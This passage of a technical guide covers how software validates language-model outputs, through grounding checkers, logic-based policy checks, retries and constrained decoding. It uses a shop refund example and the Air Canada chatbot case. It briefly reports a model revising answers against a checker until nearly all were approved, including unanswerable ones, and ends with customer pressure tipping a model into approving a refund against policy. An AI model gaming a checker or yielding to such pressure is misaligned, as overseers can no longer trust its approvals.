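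A validator that rejects an answer if any claim is flagged can reject many fully supported answers. If a checker keeps 81.9 percent of supported claims and its errors are independent, an answer with five supported claims passes only 37 percent of the time (0.819⁵). Individual flags are also often wrong when most claims are supported. On the largest dataset, where 92 percent of the claims are supported, GauntletScore's results imply that only about one flag in three was correct.

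Two checkers with nearly the same accuracy can also make different errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a model that returns a decision and a probability but no text. Their balanced accuracy on 495 claims was almost the same, at 73.8 and 73.3 percent, but Astra passed 14.1 percent of the unsupported claims and Jev 23.2 percent. Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims and Jev less than five cents. A shop that wants to stop false promises should compare checkers on the share of unsupported claims they pass.

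### Policies written as logic

A program that could read the policy as exact rules could prove that an answer follows from them. Amazon Web Services offers such a system, called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) first described it. The results below come from a later version of the paper by An, Bayless and colleagues.

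Language models first translate the policy into variables and logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. For each answer, three language models then translate the question and answer into a set of stated facts P and a conclusion C. If the translations disagree, the system by default reports that the text is ambiguous. Otherwise a solver, a program that works out what follows from logical formulas, compares them with the policy rules M:

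- valid: M and P together prove C
- invalid: M and P together prove that C is false
- satisfiable: C could be true or false
- impossible: P contradicts M

Suppose the shop owes a refund if and only if the item was delivered at most 30 days ago and cost at most $100. An answer that grants the refund for an $80 kettle delivered 24 days ago is valid. If the text leaves out the delivery date, the verdict is "satisfiable", and the solver gives one example in which the refund is due and one in which it isn't.

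An, Bayless and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 563 questions and answers, using policy translations that nobody had corrected. It approved 10 of 558 bad answers and 169 of 1,131 good ones (14.9 percent). The paper reports 99.4 percent soundness, but that score is based on the 10 errors as a share of all 1,689 decisions, so a system that approved nothing would score 100 percent. Of the answers the system approved, 5.6 percent were wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers directly, with extended reasoning, 7.3 percent of its approvals were wrong, and it approved 55 percent of the good answers. The logical check approved far fewer bad answers than Claude did, mostly because it approved far fewer answers overall.

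The solver's proofs are exact, but they apply only to the translation. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, the text first said that passengers who don't take a flight that operated get no refund, and gave exceptions later, such as for passengers denied boarding. The automatic translation turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions, which contradicted the later rule, and the system marked a correct answer as impossible. The policy also offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it, so a person has to settle that question before the rule can be translated into logic.

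Several hours of human correction raised the share of good answers approved from 25 to 45.5 percent and eliminated both wrong approvals. But the test had only 18 bad answers, and approving none of them is compatible with a true wrong-approval rate of up to 15 percent.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett look for translation errors automatically by turning the logic back into ordinary language, translating that into logic again, and checking whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Agreement is only evidence of a good translation, because an exception lost in the original translation would probably be missing from both versions. Stronger proofs have the same limit. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks an agent's actions with a procedure proved correct in the proof language Lean, but its guarantees hold only relative to the formal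 policy and trusted inputs.

### What to put in the error message

A retry works better if the error message includes options that would pass. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small open models plan moves in 50 short text games, with up to four attempts per game. When the error message gave only the position of the impossible command, a Qwen model won 28 percent of the games and a Llama model won 16 percent. When the message also listed commands that would work, the Qwen model won 72 percent and the Llama model won 58 percent. A message that repeated the rejected command without listing alternatives barely helped. On 15 of the games, allowing eight attempts instead of four with the position-only message brought no further wins.

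For the shop, "$95 is more than the $80 this customer paid" is therefore a better message than "invalid amount". But a list of permitted values can lead the model to pick one that passes validation but is wrong. If the message gives only the $100 limit, for example, the model may offer $100.

Some error messages report one fault and leave out another. In Verma's test, which also allowed four attempts per step, 948 of 973 runs finished, and 24 of the other 25 used Claude Haiku 4.5. That model had wrapped its early outputs in formatting marks, so the program reported unreadable text and didn't mention that a field was also too long. The same field stayed over its limit on every attempt in all 24 runs, but in 23 of them the model received the length error only once before its attempts ran out.

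### Retry arithmetic

Suppose that 10 percent of first attempts fail and that the validator catches every failure. If every request has a 10 percent chance of failing on each attempt, independently of the other attempts, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. But if all the failures come from the tenth of requests that always fail because of something in their context, 10 percent of requests will still fail no matter how many times they are retried.

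In general, let fᵢ be the chance that request i fails on any one attempt. After K attempts at each of N requests,

share still failing = (1/N) Σᵢ fᵢᴷ

Both examples have a 10 percent failure rate on first attempts, so a company can't tell from that rate which one it is dealing with, but it can find out by rerunning the failed requests. About 10 percent of them will fail again if the failures are independent, and all of them will if the context caused the failures.

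In published results, retries are far from independent. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, cites a programming agent that solved 76.1 percent of a set of real software problems on its first attempt. Independent attempts would have solved 98.6 percent within three tries, but the agent solved 81.2 percent. Yang blames failed attempts that stay in the context, and calculates that they raise the error rate per step sevenfold. His model fits the result almost perfectly because he derived the higher error rate from that same 81.2 percent. His other data suggest a different cause. An agent that started afresh each time, with no failed attempts in its context, solved 33.2 percent on its first try and 49.5 percent within five, while independent attempts would have solved 86.7 percent. Some problems must have been much harder for it than others. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also found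 that particular numbers in simple mathematics problems repeatedly led a model to the same mistake.

Measured context flips are closer to the case in which the same requests keep failing. Zhang and colleagues found that adding nonsense text changed results mainly on a small share of questions, and that these changes recurred between runs. But a retry can still succeed even when context greatly lowers a request's success rate. On the worst tenth of science questions for Mistral Large 3, the average loss was 53 percentage points. If a request that normally succeeds 90 percent of the time lost that much, it would succeed 37 percent of the time, and three attempts would all fail with probability 0.63³, or 25 percent.

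A retry, like a vote, is therefore more useful if something changes between attempts. The software can leave out the long chat and the rejected draft, or switch to another model.

Retries also give wrong answers more chances to get past an imperfect validator. If the model keeps writing unsupported claims and the validator passes each with probability e, independently, then

chance that one passes within K attempts = 1 − (1 − e)ᴷ

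With the 14.1 percent measured for GPT-6 Astra, this comes to 37 percent after three attempts. An, Bayless and colleagues saw a similar effect when a model used feedback from a checker to revise its answers for up to ten rounds. With a single Claude model as the checker, approvals rose from 42.0 to 99.8 percent. The approved answers included those to all 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the source. The logical check raised approvals only from 10.5 to 23.6 percent and approved an answer to one of the 14.

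### The Air Canada refund

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduced rate, but Air Canada refused. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The tribunal found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another.

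A schema check would have passed the reply, which was well-formed text. A permission check before payment would not have helped either, because the chatbot paid nothing and the airline refused the refund. A link check would also have passed the reply, since the link led to the correct page.

A grounding check against that page would probably have caught the error. The best checkers still miss almost a quarter of unsupported claims on average, but this case should be easier than most because the reply directly contradicts the page. The check would have needed the current page rather than an outdated copy that agreed with the chatbot. A logical check would have returned "invalid" if its rules included the ban on applying after travel.

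Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The exchange took place weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the reply may have been stored text rather than the output of a language model. In that case, retries would have produced the same words, but the airline could have found the mistake before launch with a single comparison of its stored replies and its policy pages.

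## Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break the required format as the model writes, so every record the model completes has the right format. An output validator, by contrast, can reject a record only after the model has written it.

### Blocking tokens step by step

Suppose the shop wants each decision as a record with one field, written in JSON, a widely used text format for data:

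`{"decision": "deny"}`

The value must be "approve", "deny" or "escalate". The software first compiles this rule into a state machine, which lists the possible positions in the record and the characters that may follow each one. At the start, the state machine allows only the opening brace and the field name. It then allows the letters of one of the three words, followed by the closing quotation mark and brace, and the end of the output.

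At each step the model computes its logits as usual. The software finds the set V of tokens that are legal in the current state and changes the logits of all the others to minus infinity. Softmax gives those tokens a probability of zero and scales up the rest. Write p(v | y) for the probability of token v after the prompt and the output so far, y. The new probability of a legal token is

p′(v | y) = p(v | y) / Z(y)

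where Z(y) is the sum of p(v | y) over all the tokens in V. Programmers call this masking. Suppose the model has reached the value of the field, with these probabilities:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| den | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| esc | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| yes | 0.15 | 0 |
| refund | 0.05 | 0 |

Here Z is 0.80. The software draws a token at random from the last column. If it draws "den", only "y" can follow, so "y" gets a probability of 1 however low its original probability was. The closing quotation mark and brace follow in the same way.

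The set V depends only on the grammar and the output so far, so a long chat can't add a fourth allowed decision to this field, although it can weaken a guard model.

Masking ignores what the blocked tokens mean. "Yes" means approval, but masking divides its 15 percent among all three decisions in proportion to their probabilities. The prompt should therefore name the permitted words, so that the model puts little probability on anything else. *The Format Tax* excluded constrained decoding with no format instructions in the prompt because that combination produced incoherent text.

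The guarantee also applies only to output that finishes. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that output that terminates under masking always conforms to the grammar, but a length limit can cut a record off partway through. Such truncation may be why masking raised the share of valid outputs in *The Format Tax* from 55.7 percent to 92.2 percent rather than to 100.

### Tokens and grammar symbols

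A grammar describes a record in symbols, such as a brace, a quotation mark or the word "deny". The model's tokens have different boundaries, so "deny" may be two tokens, and a single token may contain both the closing quotation mark and the brace. The software must check, character by character, whether each token would fit at the current position, even if the token ends partway through a symbol.

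*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small formal language with the operators "bvand", "bvor" and "bvlshr". After the tokens "b" and "v", the parser, which tracks complete symbols, is still at the position where an operator should start. A second component, the lexer, tracks the unfinished symbol and has narrowed the options to those three operators, so the next token may begin with "a", "o" or "l", but not with "x".

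A naive implementation is very slow. According to *GRID* (2026), it parses the whole output so far for every candidate token at every step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token record would take five million parses.

Researchers were already blocking illegal tokens in 2019, but most current tools build on a method that Brandon Willard and Rémi Louf described in 2023 and released as the program Outlines. The method compiles the format into a state machine in advance, so the software can mostly look up the legal tokens during generation. A plain state machine is enough for a record with fixed fields. If lists can be nested to any depth, the software also has to track which brackets are still open. XGrammar does this with a pushdown automaton, a state machine with a stack for unfinished parts. For each state, it sorts tokens in advance into those that are always legal, those that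 are never legal, and a small remainder that it has to check during generation.

Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) report in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that some existing tools took more than a second per token, and others needed over 30 minutes to prepare a grammar. Their method made this preparation 17.71 times faster.

Agents make grammars harder to prepare in advance, because each request may offer the model a different set of tools, each with its own schema. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, built 100 grammars from random sets of tools, and no two were the same. With 100 tools per request, however, 79.9 percent of the grammars' smaller parts had appeared before. XGrammar-2 therefore stores these parts and reuses them across grammars, and it prepares many states only when the output reaches them. In tests with tool calls, it compiled a grammar in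 about 10 milliseconds, while XGrammar took more than 1,000. Complete requests took at most 6 percent longer than without constraints. llguidance, a rival program, added between 0.25 and more than 1 millisecond per token. These are the developers' own comparisons, but the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted XGrammar-2.

A length limit, such as the 400 characters allowed for the shop's message to the customer, can create hundreds of nearly identical states. XGrammar-2 merges most of them and counts repetitions instead. On a large collection of real schemas, this reduced average preparation time from 535 to 5 milliseconds.

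### How masking distorts probabilities

Suppose the model is about to fill in the decision for a kettle that the customer may have damaged. It begins with "approve" with probability 0.9 and writes "escalate" with probability 0.1. It always closes the quotation mark after "escalate". After "approve", it closes the quotation mark with probability only 0.01 and almost always continues with "after inspection", which the schema doesn't allow.

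Both first words are legal, so masking leaves their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. Once the model has written "approve", the closing quotation mark is the only legal token, so masking raises its probability from 0.01 to 1. The model therefore gives an unconditional approval 90 percent of the time.

The shop could instead let the model write freely, discard every illegal record and try again. A legal "approve" has probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and a legal "escalate" has probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Among the records that survive, the share of approvals is

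0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) = 8.3 percent

| Output | Free writing | Masking | Discarding and retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| "approve" | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| "escalate" | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |
| Anything illegal | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

The two methods differ because masking only tests whether a token can lead to a legal record. It ignores how likely the model is to produce one after that token. To match the last column, the software would have to weight each token as follows:

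new probability of v ∝ p(v | y) × c(y, v)

where c(y, v) is the probability that the model, writing freely after v, would end up with a legal record. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call this quantity expected future grammaticality. In the example it is 0.01 for "approve" and 1 for "escalate". Masking in effect rounds every value above zero up to 1.

Park and colleagues showed the effect in Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, it produced one about 90 percent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. Under masking, the output ended in 1 only about 30 percent of the time, because the model often began with 0 and then had to add four more zeros.

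### Grammar-aligned decoding

Methods that try to enforce the format without this distortion are called grammar-aligned decoding. Discarding illegal outputs and retrying gives exactly the right probabilities, but it can be slow. In the kettle example, 10.9 percent of unconstrained outputs are legal, so it takes about nine attempts on average. A long program in a strict language could take millions of attempts.

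Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, which starts as ordinary masking and learns from each output it generates. After one forced approval of the kettle, it records that the legal branch after "approve" has only 1 percent of the probability there. From the second output on, it chooses "approve" 8.3 percent of the time.

Realistic grammars have far more branches, and ASAp has to discover them one output at a time. On some tasks it had barely moved closer to the target after 2,000 outputs. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging.

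A newer method, SHIM, does this learning in advance. Özgü and colleagues let a model write 1,000 outputs without constraints and recorded the parser and lexer state after each token and whether the finished output was legal. They then trained a very small statistical model to estimate c from the state and the next token. On 14 grammars from a program synthesis benchmark, SHIM's probabilities were four to five times closer to the target than those of masking, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. SHIM took at most a quarter longer than masking. With a full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one database query, while SHIM took 3 to 4 seconds. On one of the four database queries tested, however, plain masking was closer to the target than SHIM.

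Following the model's own probabilities is useful only to the extent that they favor good answers. The SHIM experiments measured closeness to the target, not correctness. Park and colleagues measured both and found mixed results. On one programming task, ASAp gave a correct solution in 1,588 of 2,000 outputs, compared with 12 for masking. On another, ASAp gave 69 correct solutions and masking gave 363.

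Developers can also train the model to work well under a grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) did this with reinforcement learning on a one-billion-parameter model. On the Gloss task, the trained model scored about 0.55 with a single greedy pass, compared with 0.339 for greedy decoding without this training. None of the sampling methods in the comparison improved meaningfully on 0.339, although each generated ten candidates. This approach requires retraining the model, so it suits a grammar that rarely changes.

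### The dispute over lost accuracy

In 2024 Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a structured format. Many researchers blamed masking and looked for better ways to sample. Dottxt, the company behind Outlines, replied that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained tests also differed in other ways.

*The Format Tax* separated the two possible causes by testing six open models in three conditions: with no format requirement, with a format requested in the prompt, and with the same request plus masking. Average accuracy on mathematics, science and logic questions was 61.5 percent in the first condition, 57.3 percent in the second and 55.7 percent in the third. The request accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost, and masking for 1.6. Statistical tests on 72 combinations of model, task and format found a clear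 effect in 39, and in 36 of these the effect was present before masking.

Formatted answers also tended to be shorter, by a median of 162 tokens. Answers were most likely to go from right to wrong when the format changed their length the most, in either direction. About a quarter of the answers that had been right without a format were wrong with one, whether or not the software used masking. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because the researchers sampled one answer per question at a temperature of 1.

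The results for closed models were better, though the study tested only four small ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with a format than without, and masking did not hurt their scores. GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points when asked for a format and 8.0 with masking added. Its successor, GPT-5.4 nano, did well when asked for any format and when masking enforced JSON. But when the software enforced XML, another data format, the model's mathematics score fell by 59 points. It sometimes filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained it for structured output mainly on JSON.

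### Why masking alone should do no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. Let a* be the correct answer, written as a row of tokens. The chance of generating it freely is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Masking divides each of those probabilities by the Z at that step:

p′(a*) = p(a*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

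Each Z is a sum of probabilities and can't exceed 1, so dividing by it can't make the result smaller. If the mask removes anything, at least one Z is below 1, and the correct answer becomes more likely.

The proof makes three assumptions. The prompt and any reasoning before the answer must be the same with and without masking. The grammar must allow the correct answer in the form the model would write it. And the scoring must count an answer as wrong if it breaks the format, even if a person could see it is correct.

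The distortion in the kettle example is consistent with the proof, because masking makes neither decision less likely than it was in free writing. The probability of "escalate" stays at 10 percent, and that of "approve" rises from 0.9 to 90 percent. The distortion appears only in comparison with discarding and retrying, which multiplies the probability of every legal record by the same factor, 1 / 0.109, or about 9.2. Masking multiplies the probability of "approve" by 100 and leaves that of "escalate" unchanged. It can therefore do much worse than retrying, as it does here when "escalate" is right, even though it does no worse than free writing.

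The assumption about scoring strongly affects results. On a set of school mathematics problems, Google's Gemma 2 scored 0 percent when the prompt asked for JSON and 86.7 percent with masking and a restriction to whole numbers. The 0 percent score largely reflects formatting rather than mathematical ability, because only 0.2 percent of the model's unconstrained outputs were in a form that the scoring program accepted. Nguyen and colleagues counted even a correct JSON record as a failure if the model had wrapped it in formatting marks, which many companies' software would strip.

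*The Format Tax*, by contrast, gave credit for a right answer in a malformed record. Under this scoring, masking gains nothing by repairing the format, and it can lose right answers written in a form the grammar forbids. The models also wrote their reasoning inside the formatted output, where masking can change the reasoning. The 1.6-point loss is therefore compatible with the proof, which covers only the answer that follows fixed reasoning.

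### Small models

The largest losses in accuracy come from models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave simple problems to three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and either requested a JSON format in the prompt or enforced it by masking. Masking raised the share of valid records from 61.5 to 100 percent but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7 to 11.0 percent.

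Many of those lost answers would have been useless to software, however. The table separates right answers that a person could find in the output from right answers in a valid record, in percent:

| Task | Right, prompt only | Right and valid, prompt only | Right and valid, masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 32.2 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| True-or-false logic | 36.8 | 27.2 | 33.3 |
| Tracking an object | 29.0 | 29.0 | 16.5 |
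| All five tasks | 19.7 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

In arithmetic and logic, masking produced more answers that a program could use, as the proof predicts. In object tracking it produced far fewer, even though nearly all the records were valid without masking.

The same puzzle appears in an experiment by Ray, in which a small Qwen model had to turn meeting requests into calendar records. When the model was only asked to follow the format, all 200 records were valid and 91.5 percent were correct. When masking enforced the format, all 200 were again valid, but only 48.0 percent were correct. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting. For example, a request for 30 minutes with Leo became a record with the right date, time, person and topic but a duration of 180 minutes.

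Ray gives no cause for these errors. If the proof's assumptions hold, masking alone can't explain them, because the mask has almost nothing to remove when a model already writes valid records. Something else must have differed. The decoder may have enforced a stricter form than the validity check did. JSON allows fields in any order and with varying spaces, but many decoders permit only one order, which can force a model to write fields in an order it wouldn't normally use. The serving software may also matter, since one of the other models scored differently under vLLM and SGLang with the same schema. A company that switches on masking should therefore compare the contents of the records before and after, because the share of valid records would have shown no change here.

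### Reasoning first, formatting second

Most of these studies support letting the model work out the answer in ordinary text and applying the format afterwards. The software can do this with two calls, one to answer and one to convert the answer into a record. It can also use a single call that starts unconstrained and turns the mask on when a certain marker appears. XGrammar-2 supports switching in both directions, so an agent can write a sentence, call a tool in a strict format and then return to free text.

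In *The Format Tax*, using two calls instead of one raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average. It clearly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened two. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning raised accuracy by 9.2 points and improved 43 combinations, but worsened eleven. On a separate writing test, built-in reasoning often failed to help, while using two calls recovered part of the lost quality.

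Ray found a similar gain in a smaller test of four small models. The models got 26.8 percent of the problems right when they had to put the answer straight into a record, 36.5 percent when the record also had a field for a short explanation, and 40.7 percent when they solved the problem first and then filled in the record.

Nguyen and colleagues compared reasoning inside a JSON field with free reasoning followed by a JSON answer. The task was to join the last letters of four names, and the software enforced the format in both cases. The table shows accuracy in percent:

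| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Reasoning first, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 2.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 9.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | 93.3 | 95.7 |

The benefit was huge for the weakest models and small for the newer ones, and one model did slightly worse. Switching within a single call added fewer than 15 tokens, while a second call nearly doubled the token count.

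The order of the fields matters for the same reason. The shop's record in the previous section began with the decision and ended with the message to the customer. A model generates each token from those before it, so an explanation that comes after the decision can't improve it. If the shop wants the model to count the days since delivery, the count has to come before the decision.

### Restrictions on content

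A grammar can restrict a field's content as well as its format. In the test with four names, Nguyen and colleagues required an answer of exactly four letters. One model correctly identified the letters as o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya" without the restriction and "oyaa" with it. When Llama 3 reasoned first, its accuracy was 53.6 percent with only JSON enforced and 71.0 percent with the four-letter rule added.

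Such a rule helps when it excludes only wrong answers. In another test, models were prompted to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the software allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing". The best model's accuracy fell from 94.6 to 85.8 percent.

A limit on content can also hide a mistake that a validator would have caught. Suppose the shop builds its $100 limit into the grammar, and the model is about to write a refund of 140, one digit at a time. The grammar allows the 1 and the 4, since 14 is below the limit, but it doesn't allow the 0, so the model has to stop, and the customer gets $14. If the schema allowed any positive amount, the model would write 140, and the business rules would reject the record and send it back or pass it to a colleague.

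A list with too few options has a similar effect. Suppose the delivery date is missing, and a model writing freely would ask for it 90 percent of the time, approve 6 percent and deny 4 percent. If the schema offers only "approve" and "deny", masking turns this into 60 percent approvals and 40 percent denials, and the record does not show that the date was missing. Adding "escalate" to the list at least gives the model a permitted way to avoid guessing.

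### Two valid decisions

Even a well-designed grammar leaves the choice between legal decisions to the model. If "approve" and "deny" are both single tokens, masking divides their probabilities by the same Z, so their ratio stays as it was:

p′(approve) / p′(deny) = p(approve) / p(deny) = exp(m)

where m is the gap between their logits. Anything in the context that moves this gap has the same effect on the odds with masking as without it.

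Suppose a customer asks for a refund 32 days after an order arrived, two days past the 30-day limit. With only the policy page in the context, the gap is −0.2, and greedy decoding gives "deny". Over a long chat, the customer insists several times that the shop promised a refund, and the gap rises to 0.1, so greedy decoding gives "approve". The grammar accepts both records because a grammar for the decision field doesn't include the delivery date or the 30-day rule.
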